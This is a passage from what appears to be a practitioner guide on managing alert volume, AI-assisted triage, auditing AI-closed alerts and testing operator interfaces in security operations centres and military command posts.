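A missed threat raises no alert, so a team has to look for misses among the events the system didn't flag. Under Setting B, only about one in 10,000 of these events is a miss, so checking 1,000 at random would probably find none. Reviewing the events that scored just below the threshold is more productive, though it won't find a threat that the detector scored as entirely harmless. For a predictable change, such as the start of a major exercise or a conflict, a team can test a second threshold in advance and name the person who decides when to switch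 to it.

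## Handling many alerts under workload

Even a well-chosen threshold can leave operators with more alerts than they have time to examine. Designers then have to decide which alerts to combine, put first or hide for a while, and when to interrupt operators. Much of the evidence comes from security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks. For *True attacks, attack attempts, or benign triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts over four years from the centre that protects an American supercomputing site, about 79,000 a day. In a talk about the study, Yang (2024) counted 227 reports of true attacks there between 2002 and 2022.

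### What fills the queue

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. The 99 per cent in the title is an estimate by one interviewee, who added that "we still have to look at them".

Most of these alerts were not detector errors. The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, from benign triggers, where the activity matched the rule exactly but had a legitimate purpose. One company sells a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale sets off an alert. In another centre, analysts spent time on a flood of unusual network traffic from a new security tool that the networking team, who sat next to them, had not told them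 about. Raising the threshold would do little in either case, because the software lacks a fact about the business.

It is less clear how much harm the volume does. In an interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem, and explaining that result was one aim of Alahmadi and colleagues' later study. Industry surveys report more distress. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 SANS Institute survey in which two-thirds of teams could not keep pace with their alerts. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a Vectra AI survey in which practitioners blamed their tools for false positives and burnout. SANS sells security training, and Vectra sells a kind of tool that competes with the ones practitioners blamed. These surveys are good evidence that the complaint is common, but they provide little evidence of how many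 attacks teams miss.

### Combining duplicates and grouping by incident

Many alert systems produce one alert for each unusual measurement, so a single fault or attack sets off dozens. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident at a nuclear power station. It also cites a 1983 study in which only 7 per cent of alarms led an operator to act.

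Removing duplicates means showing one entry with a count when the same alert repeats. Grouping goes further and joins different alerts that probably have one cause, usually because they involve the same machine, person or aircraft within a short time. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, used a real example from a European centre. A scheduled scan for weaknesses in the network set off 15 alerts, based on 2,034 logged events over four hours. At 15 minutes each, the alerts would take an analyst 225 minutes. As a group, they need one decision, and the company's list of equipment, which identifies the machine as a scanner, nearly makes it for the analyst. A grouped entry might read:

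> **Port scans from one internal machine:** 15 alerts, 09:02 to 12:58
> Equipment list: company vulnerability scanner, runs daily from 09:00 to 13:00
> New today: also contacted the payroll server

Grouping can hide an attack among familiar alerts. For example, an intruder who took over a security scanner would produce alerts much like the scanner's usual ones. The software should therefore give a group the priority of its most serious alert, and reopen a closed group when a new kind of alert joins it. Broad groups save more time but are more likely to combine unrelated events, so a team should test its grouping rule on past incidents and count how many it would have hidden.

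Analysts can miss information that is available to them. Moosmann and colleagues showed six such cases to 12 full-time analysts from the centre, who had all their usual tools. The analysts correctly judged whether the alert was a real problem in 83 per cent of answers, but gave the right cause in only 39 per cent. Some complained that information was missing when their tools contained it. Neither expertise nor self-confidence was related to how well they explained their decisions. The sample was small and came from one centre, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but they are a reason to put the cause in the grouped entry instead of leaving analysts to search for it.

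### Ranking by consequence and time left

Most queues sort alerts by severity, which can make an operator miss an alert that there was time to handle. Suppose that an analyst in the air operations centre has three:

| Alert | Harm if ignored | Time left | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar feed is failing | Severe | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Track has turned towards a defended area | Severe | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
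| Drone is low on fuel | Moderate | 8 minutes | 3 minutes |

If the analyst starts with the radar feed, the track has to wait until the fifth minute, which is too late. If the list sorts by time left, the analyst finishes the track by minute two, the drone by minute five and the feed by minute ten, all in time. When there isn't time for every alert, the ones with the most serious consequences should come first. If the drone also had only four minutes left, the analyst could deal with it or the track but not both, and should choose the track. Sorting by time left requires an estimate of that time, which nobody has for many security alerts. A rough class, such as "minutes", "today" or "this week", is better than nothing.

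Ranking also fails when too many alerts have the top rank. The usual recommendation for process plants, such as refineries and power stations, is 80 per cent low-priority alarms, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives the actual split as 25 per cent low, 40 per cent medium and 35 per cent high.

Two linked experiments tested whether grouping alarms by priority speeds up responses. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), students on a pipeline simulator responded faster when the display grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them by time. The benefit was clear at 20 alarms in ten minutes, where students dealt with urgent alarms sooner by leaving minor ones until later. In the follow-up, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, 25 pipeline and refinery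 operators handled alarms for an hour at a time. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, 80 per cent of the operators preferred the grouped display, but it helped them less than it had the students. The students had faced equal numbers of high, medium and low priority alarms, while only 5 per cent of the operators' alarms were high priority, so there was less for the grouping to separate.

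An alert at the bottom of a ranked list may never reach the top if new ones keep arriving above it. The team can let priority rise with age or reserve part of each shift for old alerts. If the team decides that nobody will examine some low-ranked alerts, it should stop raising them, which at least makes the decision visible.

### Suppressing alerts until a set date

A benign trigger will keep producing alerts until someone suppresses it, which means telling the software to record matching events without showing them. The company that sells the "drop table" cannot simply switch off the rule, because the same rule detects real attacks on its database. It needs a narrow exception:

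> **Hide:** "drop table" alerts where the words appear only as a product name in an order
> **Reason:** normal sales
> **Owner:** night-shift lead
> **Ends:** 31 March, or when the shop's software changes
> **Hidden so far:** 412

The end date matters because people may forget an exception exists after the reason for it has gone. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described a flood of accurate alerts about outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly run. If a company plans to replace them in June, it makes sense to hide the alerts until then, but hiding them permanently would conceal any machines the replacement missed. The alerts should return on the end date unless the owner renews the exception, and someone should check any sudden change in the number of hidden alerts.

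Software can also learn from analysts' past decisions which alerts to suppress. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) cites one such system, AACT, which cut an operational centre's workload by more than 60 per cent. Such a system also learns to hide real alerts that analysts have been dismissing without looking.

### Timing interruptions

An alert that can wait should wait until the operator finishes a step, such as entering a classification. The time left sets the limit:

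longest wait = time left − work needed − safety margin

With a five-minute margin, the alert about the failing radar feed can be delayed by 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes, which is almost certainly long enough for the operator to reach a natural break. The alert about the track that turned towards a defended area needs to be shown immediately.

Another approach is to interrupt operators only if they have missed something. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this with 25 students, most with military training, in a simulated command centre. Each acted as a mission commander protecting a convoy, using three drones to search for missile sites. An eye tracker followed the commander's gaze on the main map display. If a drone was destroyed or the convoy entered a threatened area, and the commander had not looked at the right place within three seconds, a message, colour change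 or blinking box appeared.

Each student did one run with these cues and one without. Each run's score out of 100 combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and reports of late strikes. Scores were significantly higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but only among students who did the run without cues first. Those who had the cues first did about equally well both times (p = 0.770).

Practice could explain why the cues appeared to fail in half the sample. Suppose practice adds ten points to the second run and the cues also add ten. Students who get the cues second improve by 20 points. Students who get them first score the same both times, because the gain from practice offsets the loss of the cues. On this reading, the cues helped both groups, and practice accounted for about half the improvement in the group that got them second. Jei and colleagues also suggest that people may use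 the cues better once they know the task, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The cues did not significantly speed up the first decision after an interruption. The median time for complex decisions was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without, and for simple ones it was 5 and 4. Afterwards, 88 per cent of the students said they had not noticed the cues, and none found them annoying. It is hard to explain how a warning that most people don't remember improved their scores. The cues also appeared only on the main map, so a commander looking at another screen could miss them. Looking at the right place does not prove that a person has understood the change, so the software should still ask the operator to respond to a serious event.

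### Alarm-rate limits from process plants

Process plants have numerical limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. Three documents are the usual references:

| Document | Latest edition | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 | Edition 4, November 2024 | Guide from a British engineering users' association |
| IEC 62682 | 2022 | International standard |
| ISA-18.2 | 2016 | American standard |

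Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) mainly reorganises the guide, aligns its terms with the standards and adds material on remote sites. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) covers the same subject as ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). ISA planned to start work on a new version in 2023 and had announced none by June 2026, but the American National Standards Institute's shop labels the 2016 edition "historical". A team should therefore check for a successor before citing it in a contract.

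The best-known limits date from EEMUA's first edition in 1999. They apply to one operator, and Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, set them out as a scale:

| Alarms in ten minutes | As an average in normal running | Just after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
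| 5 to 10 | Probably too demanding | Should be manageable |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Operator likely to stop using the system |

More recent targets are similar. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* lists targets of fewer than 288 alarms a day, an average of two every ten minutes, with less than 1 per cent of ten-minute periods containing more than ten alarms. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* says an alarm flood starts when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five.

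The guide draws on industrial experience, and the evidence for its limits came later. Reising and Montgomery describe an analysis of videos of operators handling upsets in a simulator, which estimated that an alarm takes about 49 seconds on average. Research on workload suggests keeping people busy for no more than 80 per cent of the time, so each alarm needs about a minute (49 ÷ 0.8 = 61 seconds), and an operator can handle about ten in ten minutes. In the Louisiana experiments, students responded no more slowly at ten alarms in ten minutes than at one, but slowed down at 20. The professionals began to build up a queue at 30. Chemical Processing therefore calls the limits conservative, but warns that an alarm rate means little unless the operator's other work is also considered. Chemical Engineering considers ten in ten minutes possible only for short periods and with simple alarms.

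Many plants exceed the limits. Of the 37 operator consoles in Reising and Montgomery's study, about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, but 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies in the study tended to supply data from their better consoles.

EEMUA suggests that much of its guidance suits other sectors "with appropriate interpretation". For alarm rates, the interpretation has to start with how long an alert takes. A plant alarm should indicate a problem that requires a known action, while a security alert usually asks an analyst to find out whether there is a problem. The method behind the limit carries over even though the number does not:

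alerts per operator per hour = 60 × share of time available ÷ minutes per alert

An analyst who can spend 70 per cent of the shift on alerts and needs 15 minutes for each can handle 60 × 0.70 ÷ 15 = 2.8 alerts an hour. Emerson's target of fewer than 12 an hour would allow more than four times that many. An analyst in a command post who has half of each hour free and needs one minute per track can handle 60 × 0.50 ÷ 1 = 30 tracks an hour.

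Average alert rates are also less useful in a command post, because an attack may produce an hour's alerts in five minutes. The alert limit for refinery upsets is a closer comparison, and a team should test it with the alerts from a realistic attack. Unlike equipment faults in a refinery, an opponent can also deliberately trigger harmless alerts to hide a real one.

### An AI assistant in a university's security centre

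AI can reduce the time people spend on each alert or the number of alerts that reach them. Banstola and colleagues tried to reduce the time per alert in a university's security centre, where students handle routine alerts. The researchers worked there as entry-level analysts, then built an assistant using a language model that ran inside the university's network. The assistant gathers records from several tools, classifies the alert as malicious or not, and drafts a report for an analyst to review.

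The researchers handled eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the assistant, and alternated which came first.

| Order | By hand | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| By hand first (four tickets) | 63.6 minutes | 27.8 minutes |
| Assistant first (four tickets) | 41.6 minutes | 39.9 minutes |
| All eight | 105.1 minutes | 67.7 minutes |

Work was faster with the assistant on seven of the eight tickets, and the total time fell by 36 per cent. As in the eye-tracking study, familiarity with the case explains much of the difference between the rows. First attempts, which avoid this problem, averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the assistant, although on different tickets. A saving of roughly a third is therefore plausible, but the evidence is only eight tickets handled by the people who built the tool.

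In one case, the assistant classified harmless web traffic as an attack and recommended isolating the server. It had relied on the alert's description and the sender's bad reputation. After the analyst told it to examine the traffic, it identified the suspicious word "reverse" as part of an image's file name. An analyst who accepted the first report would have taken a working server offline.

### Working through a queue

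Suppose that four analysts work eight-hour shifts and have 70 per cent of their time for alerts:

4 × 480 × 0.70 = 1,344 minutes, or 89 alerts at 15 minutes each

If 300 alerts arrive, 211 go unexamined. An assistant that saved 36 per cent of the time would raise the number examined to about 140, still less than half.

If the AI closes 240 of the 300 alerts by itself, the analysts can check the other 60 in 900 minutes, with 444 minutes to spare. If three of the 300 are real and the AI wrongly closes 5 per cent of real alerts, it closes an average of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 real alerts per shift, or about one every seven shifts. Without the AI, analysts who picked 89 alerts at random would miss about two of the three real ones every shift. If they picked from a ranked list instead, the ranking would have to be very accurate to match the AI.

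However, an alert that the AI closes is harder to recover than an unexamined one, which stays in the queue where someone may come back to it. A closed alert looks finished, so the team has to audit the ones the AI closed.

### Auditing the alerts that AI closes

Checking a random 10 per cent of the closed alerts means examining 24 per shift, which takes 360 minutes and fits the time available. But each alert has only a one in ten chance of being checked, so the audit finds a wrongly closed real alert in 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 of shifts, or about one shift in 67. This assumes the auditor always recognises a real alert. At the 83 per cent accuracy of Moosmann and colleagues' analysts, it would be one shift in 80.

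An audit that finds no errors also gives only weak reassurance. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After ten shifts without an error, the team has checked 240 closures, which puts this limit at about 1.25 per cent. The AI closes 240 alerts per shift, so a 1.25 per cent error rate would mean three wrong closures per shift, equal to the number of real alerts that arrive. To show that the AI loses no more than the assumed 0.15 real alerts per shift, the team would need about 4,800 checks without an error, which would take 200 shifts.

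The same 360 minutes can find more if the team chooses the alerts better. The shares in this table are assumptions, apart from the first:

| What the auditors check | Share of lost alerts found | Finds one every |
|---|---|---|
| 24 at random | 10% | 67 shifts |
| The 24 closures the AI was least sure of | 50% | 13 shifts |
| The 18 it was least sure of, and 6 at random | 42% | 16 shifts |
| All 240, for 90 seconds each | 30% | 22 shifts |

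The mixed sample is the best choice for most teams, although it finds slightly less than checking only doubtful cases. Only the random part of the sample will reveal errors that a language model makes with confidence, and it also gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. Looking quickly at everything requires an auditor to stay alert through about 1,600 closed alerts for each real one, which people are unlikely to manage for long.

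Whatever the level of doubt, a team might always check closed alerts that involve its most important machines, and the first few alerts of any kind that the AI has not closed before. When the team confirms an attack, it should search the closed alerts for the same machine and account, since this takes little effort and starts from a known real event.

Auditors will also learn more by looking for bad reasoning as well as missed attacks. An AI that relies on a sender's reputation without checking the traffic will do so on many harmless alerts, where it reaches the right answer anyway. If it makes this mistake in 30 closures a month, a random 10 per cent audit has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). The auditor can only spot the mistake if the AI records which evidence it used, as Banstola and colleagues' assistant does.

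### Signs of overload

A team can find signs in its logs that analysts no longer have time to do the work properly, though each sign can have a harmless cause.

| Sign | What to measure | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk closing | Alerts that analysts close together without opening them | They belong to one incident |
| Shrinking notes | Checks and causes recorded per alert as the shift goes on | Familiar cases need less explanation |
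| Rising age of the oldest alert | Age at each priority level | One case is waiting for outside information |
| Private filters | Alerts that reach an analyst but never get opened | The filter is sensible, but nobody shared it |

Bulk closing is more likely where managers judge analysts by how many tickets they close, because an analyst who closes 40 alerts in a minute then looks more productive than one who spends an hour finding an attack. Alahmadi and colleagues report that some centres judge analysts this way.

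Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) describes a test of a commercial assistant made by Dropzone AI, in which 148 participants each investigated two alerts. Among those without the assistant, the completeness of investigations fell by 29 per cent from the first alert to the second, and the notes on each step became 27 per cent shorter. With the assistant, completeness fell by 16 per cent. The Cloud Security Alliance attributes the decline to fatigue, but two alerts are far less work than a shift. The alerts also concerned different systems, so the second may have needed less writing or been harder to investigate.

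Analysts using the assistant also wrote 7 per cent longer notes on each step for the second alert than for the first, even though their investigations had become less complete. Where AI drafts the notes, their length is therefore no longer a useful warning of an incomplete investigation. The team can instead count how many sources the analyst opened.

The age of the oldest alert is the hardest sign of a growing backlog to explain away. If the alerts that reach the four analysts need 1,500 minutes of work per shift, the analysts fall behind by 156 minutes, or about ten alerts, each shift. Everyone can blame a shortfall that small on a busy day, but after 20 shifts more than 200 alerts are waiting. Age should be shown separately for each priority level, because a growing backlog of minor alerts may be tolerable, but a day-old urgent alert is not.

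Private filters, such as an email rule that moves one tool's alerts to a folder, are the hardest to find. Analysts set them up for the same reason that nurses disable alarms on wearable monitors. Punishing analysts for this will make the filters harder to find. Analysts know which alerts waste their time, so the team can ask each of them what they ignore and turn the good answers into shared exceptions with an owner and an end date.

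## Testing the interface before and after it enters service

Private filters and bulk closing show up only after a system is in use, but a design team can find many faults earlier by testing the interface with the people who will use it. Testing the AI alone cannot replace this. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, a 2025 paper on novices using AI agents, notes that evaluations of agents focus on technical competence and leave out usability, trust and satisfaction. A sensible test plan has four steps, ordered from the cheapest to the most realistic.

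| Step | Who takes part | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert inspection | Three to five specialists | Missing controls, unclear labels | Whether operators catch errors |
| Usability rounds | About five operators per round | Steps that confuse many people | Rare problems, effects of workload |
| Simulation | As many operators as possible, with their usual workload | How well people and AI decide together | Habits that form over months |
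| Monitoring in service | Everyone | Drift, workarounds, fatigue | Errors that nobody discovers |

### Inspecting the screens against guidelines

In an expert inspection, several specialists separately check the screens against a list of guidelines and note where the design breaks them. The best-known list for AI comes from Microsoft. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research into 18 guidelines. Designers should, for example, make clear how often the system may be wrong, make its output easy to dismiss or correct, and notify people when its capabilities change. Forty-nine practitioners then tried the guidelines on 20 products, such as music recommenders, navigation apps and voice assistants, to test whether they were clear and relevant. The exercise didn't test whether following the guidelines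 reduces users' errors.

More recent work extends the method to AI agents. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2019 guidelines suit bounded tasks such as search and recommendations. They derived 14 principles from 106 papers and used them to inspect nine agents. The additions cover sharing control during a long task, what an agent should remember about a user's goals, and how the person and the agent can recover together from a misunderstanding. The researchers did the inspections themselves, so other teams may find the principles harder to apply.

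One of their principles puts consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy, because people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. This agrees with Lee and See's account of operators who learn to work around a constant fault. The principle needs care in defence, because an opponent can also learn a predictable error and exploit it.

An inspector who applied either list to the analyst's "civil airliner" panel might notice that it has no button for correcting the label and doesn't show how often such labels are wrong. The team can inspect sketches in this way before anyone writes code. The inspection identifies likely problems, but operators may not have them in practice.

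### Watching a few operators at a time

In a usability round, each operator works through a few realistic tasks and says aloud what they are thinking, while the team watches where they hesitate or go wrong. The chance of seeing a given problem at least once depends on how many operators take part and how many of them it affects:

chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − share of operators affected)ⁿ

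If a button confuses 30 per cent of operators, a test with five operators has an 83 per cent chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.7⁵). If a problem affects only 5 per cent, the chance falls to 23 per cent, and the team would need 59 operators to raise it to 95 per cent. Small tests are therefore likely to find common problems, but they provide little evidence that rare ones are absent.

A team with 15 operators will usually learn more from three rounds of five than from one round of 15, because it can fix the design between rounds and then test the fixes. It should not measure speed or error rates in these sessions, because talking aloud slows people down and an operator with someone sitting beside them probably checks more carefully than one alone on a night shift.

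### Simulating the job with right and wrong advice

The simulation should compare the operators alone, the AI alone and the two together, on cases whose answers the team knows. It has to include cases where the AI is wrong. Here is an invented result for 1,000 recorded tracks, each either civil or military:

| | Correct when the AI was right (900 tracks) | Correct when the AI was wrong (100 tracks) | Correct overall |
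|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 720 | 70 | 79.0% |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Analysts with the AI | 870 | 27 | 89.7% |

The middle row shows that the analysts added nothing to the AI's score, since they corrected 27 of its errors but overturned 30 of its right labels. A trial that compared only the first and last rows would miss this and show only that the AI had raised accuracy by nearly 11 points. The column for wrong labels shows automation bias, because analysts could identify 70 of those tracks alone but only 27 after seeing the AI's answer. The organisation may still want the analysts if the 27 errors they caught were the dangerous ones, so the team should also count errors by the harm they would do.

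*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes a simulation that included wrong advice. Fourteen military pilots and 14 novices sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four drones during attacks on enemy air defences. In each of four missions, they had to tell real targets from decoys among five tracks. The tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score, and a score above 80 per cent meant they should treat the track as a target. The researchers controlled whether the scores were right, and participants could check them by opening each drone's readings. Everyone flew all four missions in one of four orders, which keeps practice from favouring any one mission.

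Participants identified tracks more accurately when the advice was mostly right. But nobody flew without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the system helped them. In two missions, participants also had to fly around some fishing boats that turned hostile, but Scielzo and Lin suspect that this was not demanding enough. A team can avoid this problem by measuring how busy operators are in a normal shift, then adjusting the simulation's workload to match.

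Scielzo and Lin report that the accuracy of the first few recommendations set participants' trust for the rest of a mission, and that later changes in accuracy made no significant difference. The finding is tentative because the paper gives conflicting accounts of which recommendations were wrong in two of the missions. Still, a test team can easily guard against the effect by having some operators see the first wrong label early and others late.

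### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | What operators believe about the system | Whether the belief is justified or affects what they do |
| NASA-TLX | How demanding a whole task felt | Which moments were demanding |
| Situation-awareness probe | What operators know at a chosen moment | Whether they will act on it |
| Response time | How long a decision takes | Whether a quick answer is expert or careless |
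| Override rate | How often operators reject the AI's output | Whether they were right to reject it |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) | Whether people switch or stand firm in the right cases | What they do when they see the advice first |

Two trust questionnaires are common in this field. The scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 has 12 statements, some about suspicion and others about confidence and reliability. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), from 2020, has nine, which separately measure how well people think they understand the system and how well they think it performs. A team can compare the answers about understanding with results from a short factual quiz that includes questions such as what the classifier does when it loses radar data. Operators who report good understanding but fail the quiz need better training or a clearer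 display.

A trust score is of little use unless the team compares it with the system's accuracy. In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet at any time, and a reminder blinked after 45 seconds. The ratings followed accuracy well, averaging 3.82 in missions with better advice and 2.37 in the others, but they did not correlate significantly with performance.

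Scores on a longer trust questionnaire after each mission did correlate with how accurately people identified tracks (r = 0.41). But better advice raised both trust and accuracy, so the correlation could arise even if trusting participants did no better than sceptical ones within each mission. Among the US Army aviators described earlier, trust ratings did not predict use of the automation either.

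NASA-TLX scores were linked to performance in only one of the four missions. Body sensors were no more useful. The cockpit's metal shell blocked much of the wristbands' signal. In the usable data, heart-rate readings taken when people learned whether they had been right differed from those in the rest of the mission by 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, while individual readings varied by about 0.28. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to show whether a particular pilot trusts a particular recommendation.

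For a situation-awareness probe, the team pauses the simulation, blanks the screens and asks operators questions such as "Which tracks are descending?" or "Which one will reach the defended area first?" Operators can tell from the questions what the team considers important, so they may start watching for those things. The team can instead ask questions while the simulation runs, but answering them adds to the operators' workload.

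Response times are more informative when the team separates right labels from wrong ones. If analysts take six seconds over both, they probably noticed nothing unusual about the wrong ones. If they take six seconds over right labels and eleven over wrong ones, something made them hesitate, even if they then accepted the label, and the display may need to make that evidence clearer. The team also needs to separate correct overrides from mistaken ones. In the invented trial, 30 of the analysts' 57 overrides were mistakes, so the total alone would make their supervision look more careful than it was.

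### How many errors a test needs

Seeded errors are mistakes that a team places in the work to see whether operators catch them. If operators catch 27 of 30, the catch rate is 90 per cent, but another 30 errors might give a noticeably different figure. A 95 per cent interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result.

| Errors caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
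| 27 of 30 | 90% | 73% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

If operators catch 27 of 30 errors, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. That result would not be enough for a team that needs to show operators catch at least 80 per cent of errors, but 90 of 100 would be. Measures that use only part of the data are even less certain. Analyst A's RSR of 0.40, in the first section, came from four of ten tracks, which gives an interval from 12 to 74 per cent.

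These intervals assume that every answer is independent. Suppose that the 30 errors came from three operators who saw ten each, and that two of them caught all ten while the third caught seven. The result then depends heavily on who the third operator happened to be. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (errors per operator − 1) × similarity

Similarity is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person always does the same thing. If three operators each give ten answers and similarity is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 30 answers carry about as much information as 11 independent ones (30 ÷ 2.8). Ten catches out of 11 would give a confidence interval for the catch rate from 59 per cent to nearly 100. Thirty operators who each saw one error would give 30 independent answers. A team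 with few operators can still show each of them many errors, but it should analyse the results with a method that accounts for repeated answers, such as a mixed-effects model.

Comparing two designs takes even more data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 80 to 90 per cent, a team needs about 200 independent errors for each design. It usually needs fewer if every operator tries both designs, because it can then compare each operator's results on the two. Half the operators should start with the old design and half with the new one, and the cases used for each design should be different but equally hard.

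### Keeping errors as rare as they are at work

People are more likely to miss errors that seldom occur, as they are with rare hostile tracks, so a test in which a third of the labels are wrong will probably overstate the share of errors that operators catch at work. Test teams are tempted to add errors because real ones accumulate slowly. If a classifier mislabels one track in 50, an analyst who sees 200 tracks in a shift meets about four errors, and collecting 100 would take 25 shifts.

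Planting extra errors can also make checking worthwhile when it normally isn't. In the earlier example, a five-minute check was not worth making when the system was right 98 per cent of the time, because it saved only 3.2 minutes on average. If the test team plants errors in another 2 per cent of cases, the system appears to be right 96 per cent of the time and a check saves an average of 6.4 minutes. It is now worth checking everything, so the team will record more careful checking than operators will do after the test ends.

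The team can run long sessions with many operators at the real error rate, and report separately how each operator handled the first wrong label. That first response is the least affected by the test, because the operator has not yet learned to expect errors. The team can then run a shorter session with frequent errors to find out which kinds people miss. This helps improve the display, but the catch rate from the second session is a poor guide to how many errors operators would catch in normal work.

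### Planting errors in live work

Seeding errors in live work can show whether operators still check labels after six months of mostly correct ones, which a simulation can't. Airport security has long used this method, called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then displays a message after the screener responds, explaining that the weapon was not in the bag.

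A team can also use seeded errors to estimate how many real errors operators miss. If operators catch 27 of 30 seeded errors and report 18 real ones over the same period, there were probably about 18 ÷ 0.90 = 20 real errors, of which they missed two. Across the 95 per cent interval for the catch rate, the number missed ranges from less than one to about six or seven. The estimate is valid only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the best source of seeded errors is the system's own past mistakes.

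The method has risks of its own:

| Risk | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Someone acts on the false information | Keep the seeded case away from other units and systems, and remove it automatically after a set time |
| An operator dismisses a real error as a test | Require the same response to every case, and reveal each seeded error straight after the response |
| Operators learn what seeded errors look like | Vary them, and retire each one after a few uses |
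| Tests take up time in an emergency | Suspend them when workload passes a set level |
| Operators feel that managers are trying to catch them out | Tell everyone about the programme in advance, and report results by shift or design instead of by name |

For aircraft tracks, these precautions may not be enough. A false "military aircraft" label in an air picture that several units share could reach a missile crew before anyone removed it. A team should therefore seed such errors only in exercises or replays of recorded traffic, even though operators will know the aircraft are not real. Seeding is safer in work that waits for review, such as draft reports or closed security alerts.

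A low rate of seeded errors is enough to reveal a decline in the catch rate. Suppose that 20 analysts each handle 1,000 alerts a week, one of which is a seeded error. This barely changes the error rate they experience, but gives the team 20 results a week and 100 in five weeks. If analysts usually catch 90 per cent of seeded errors, they will catch 16 or fewer of the 20 in about 13 per cent of weeks by chance alone, so one such week doesn't merit much attention. They will catch 14 or fewer by chance in about 1 per cent of weeks, so if that happens the team should find out what has changed.

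After each software update, the team can run the new version on a fixed set of recorded cases and show operators the ones where the output has changed. An update that improves average accuracy may still introduce a kind of error that operators have never seen.

### Telling operators how past cases turned out

Operators find out about a seeded error within seconds, but they may wait weeks to learn whether they were right about a real case, or never learn it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what people learn when a result follows a series of decisions. They had 26 video-game players command five aircraft in a simulated naval battle lasting up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another how many to send to attack. The player then had 30 seconds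 to decide.

Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend launching them immediately and together. After a bad game, players often left their defence unchanged and delayed their attack, although attack timing affected the score less. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser for their losses.

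The evidence that players changed their behaviour is clearer than the evidence that they blamed the attack adviser. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from players' moves, and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players rated their trust in each adviser. They also suggest that players may have delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve, which someone could do without blaming the attack adviser. Every player received the final result at the end of the game, so the experiment has no group with immediate feedback for comparison and can't prove that delayed feedback caused the mistake. The strategy described as best was also only the one that had scored best in these games.

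Even so, a final score clearly gave players little help in finding the decision that mattered. Feedback for an analyst should identify the decision and the evidence available at the time:

> **Track 0412, Tuesday 14:10**
> The software labelled this track "civil airliner" at 88%, and you accepted the label after 5 seconds. Radio contact at 14:31 confirmed that it was a military transport. At 14:10, your screen showed it descending with no airport within 80 nautical miles.

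Where several AI tools contributed, the record should show each one's output separately, so that the analyst doesn't learn to distrust the wrong one.

Feedback can also mislead if the team only finds out about some cases. Someone may investigate an aircraft and report back when an analyst rejects its "airliner" label, but nobody checks if the analyst accepts it. Analysts will then hear about their unnecessary rejections but seldom about the errors they accepted, and may gradually come to trust the labels too much. To prevent this, the team can also investigate a random sample of accepted labels.

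### What standards and laws require

Defence and other large organisations often refer to five documents, which differ in who must follow them and how much they require of an interface.

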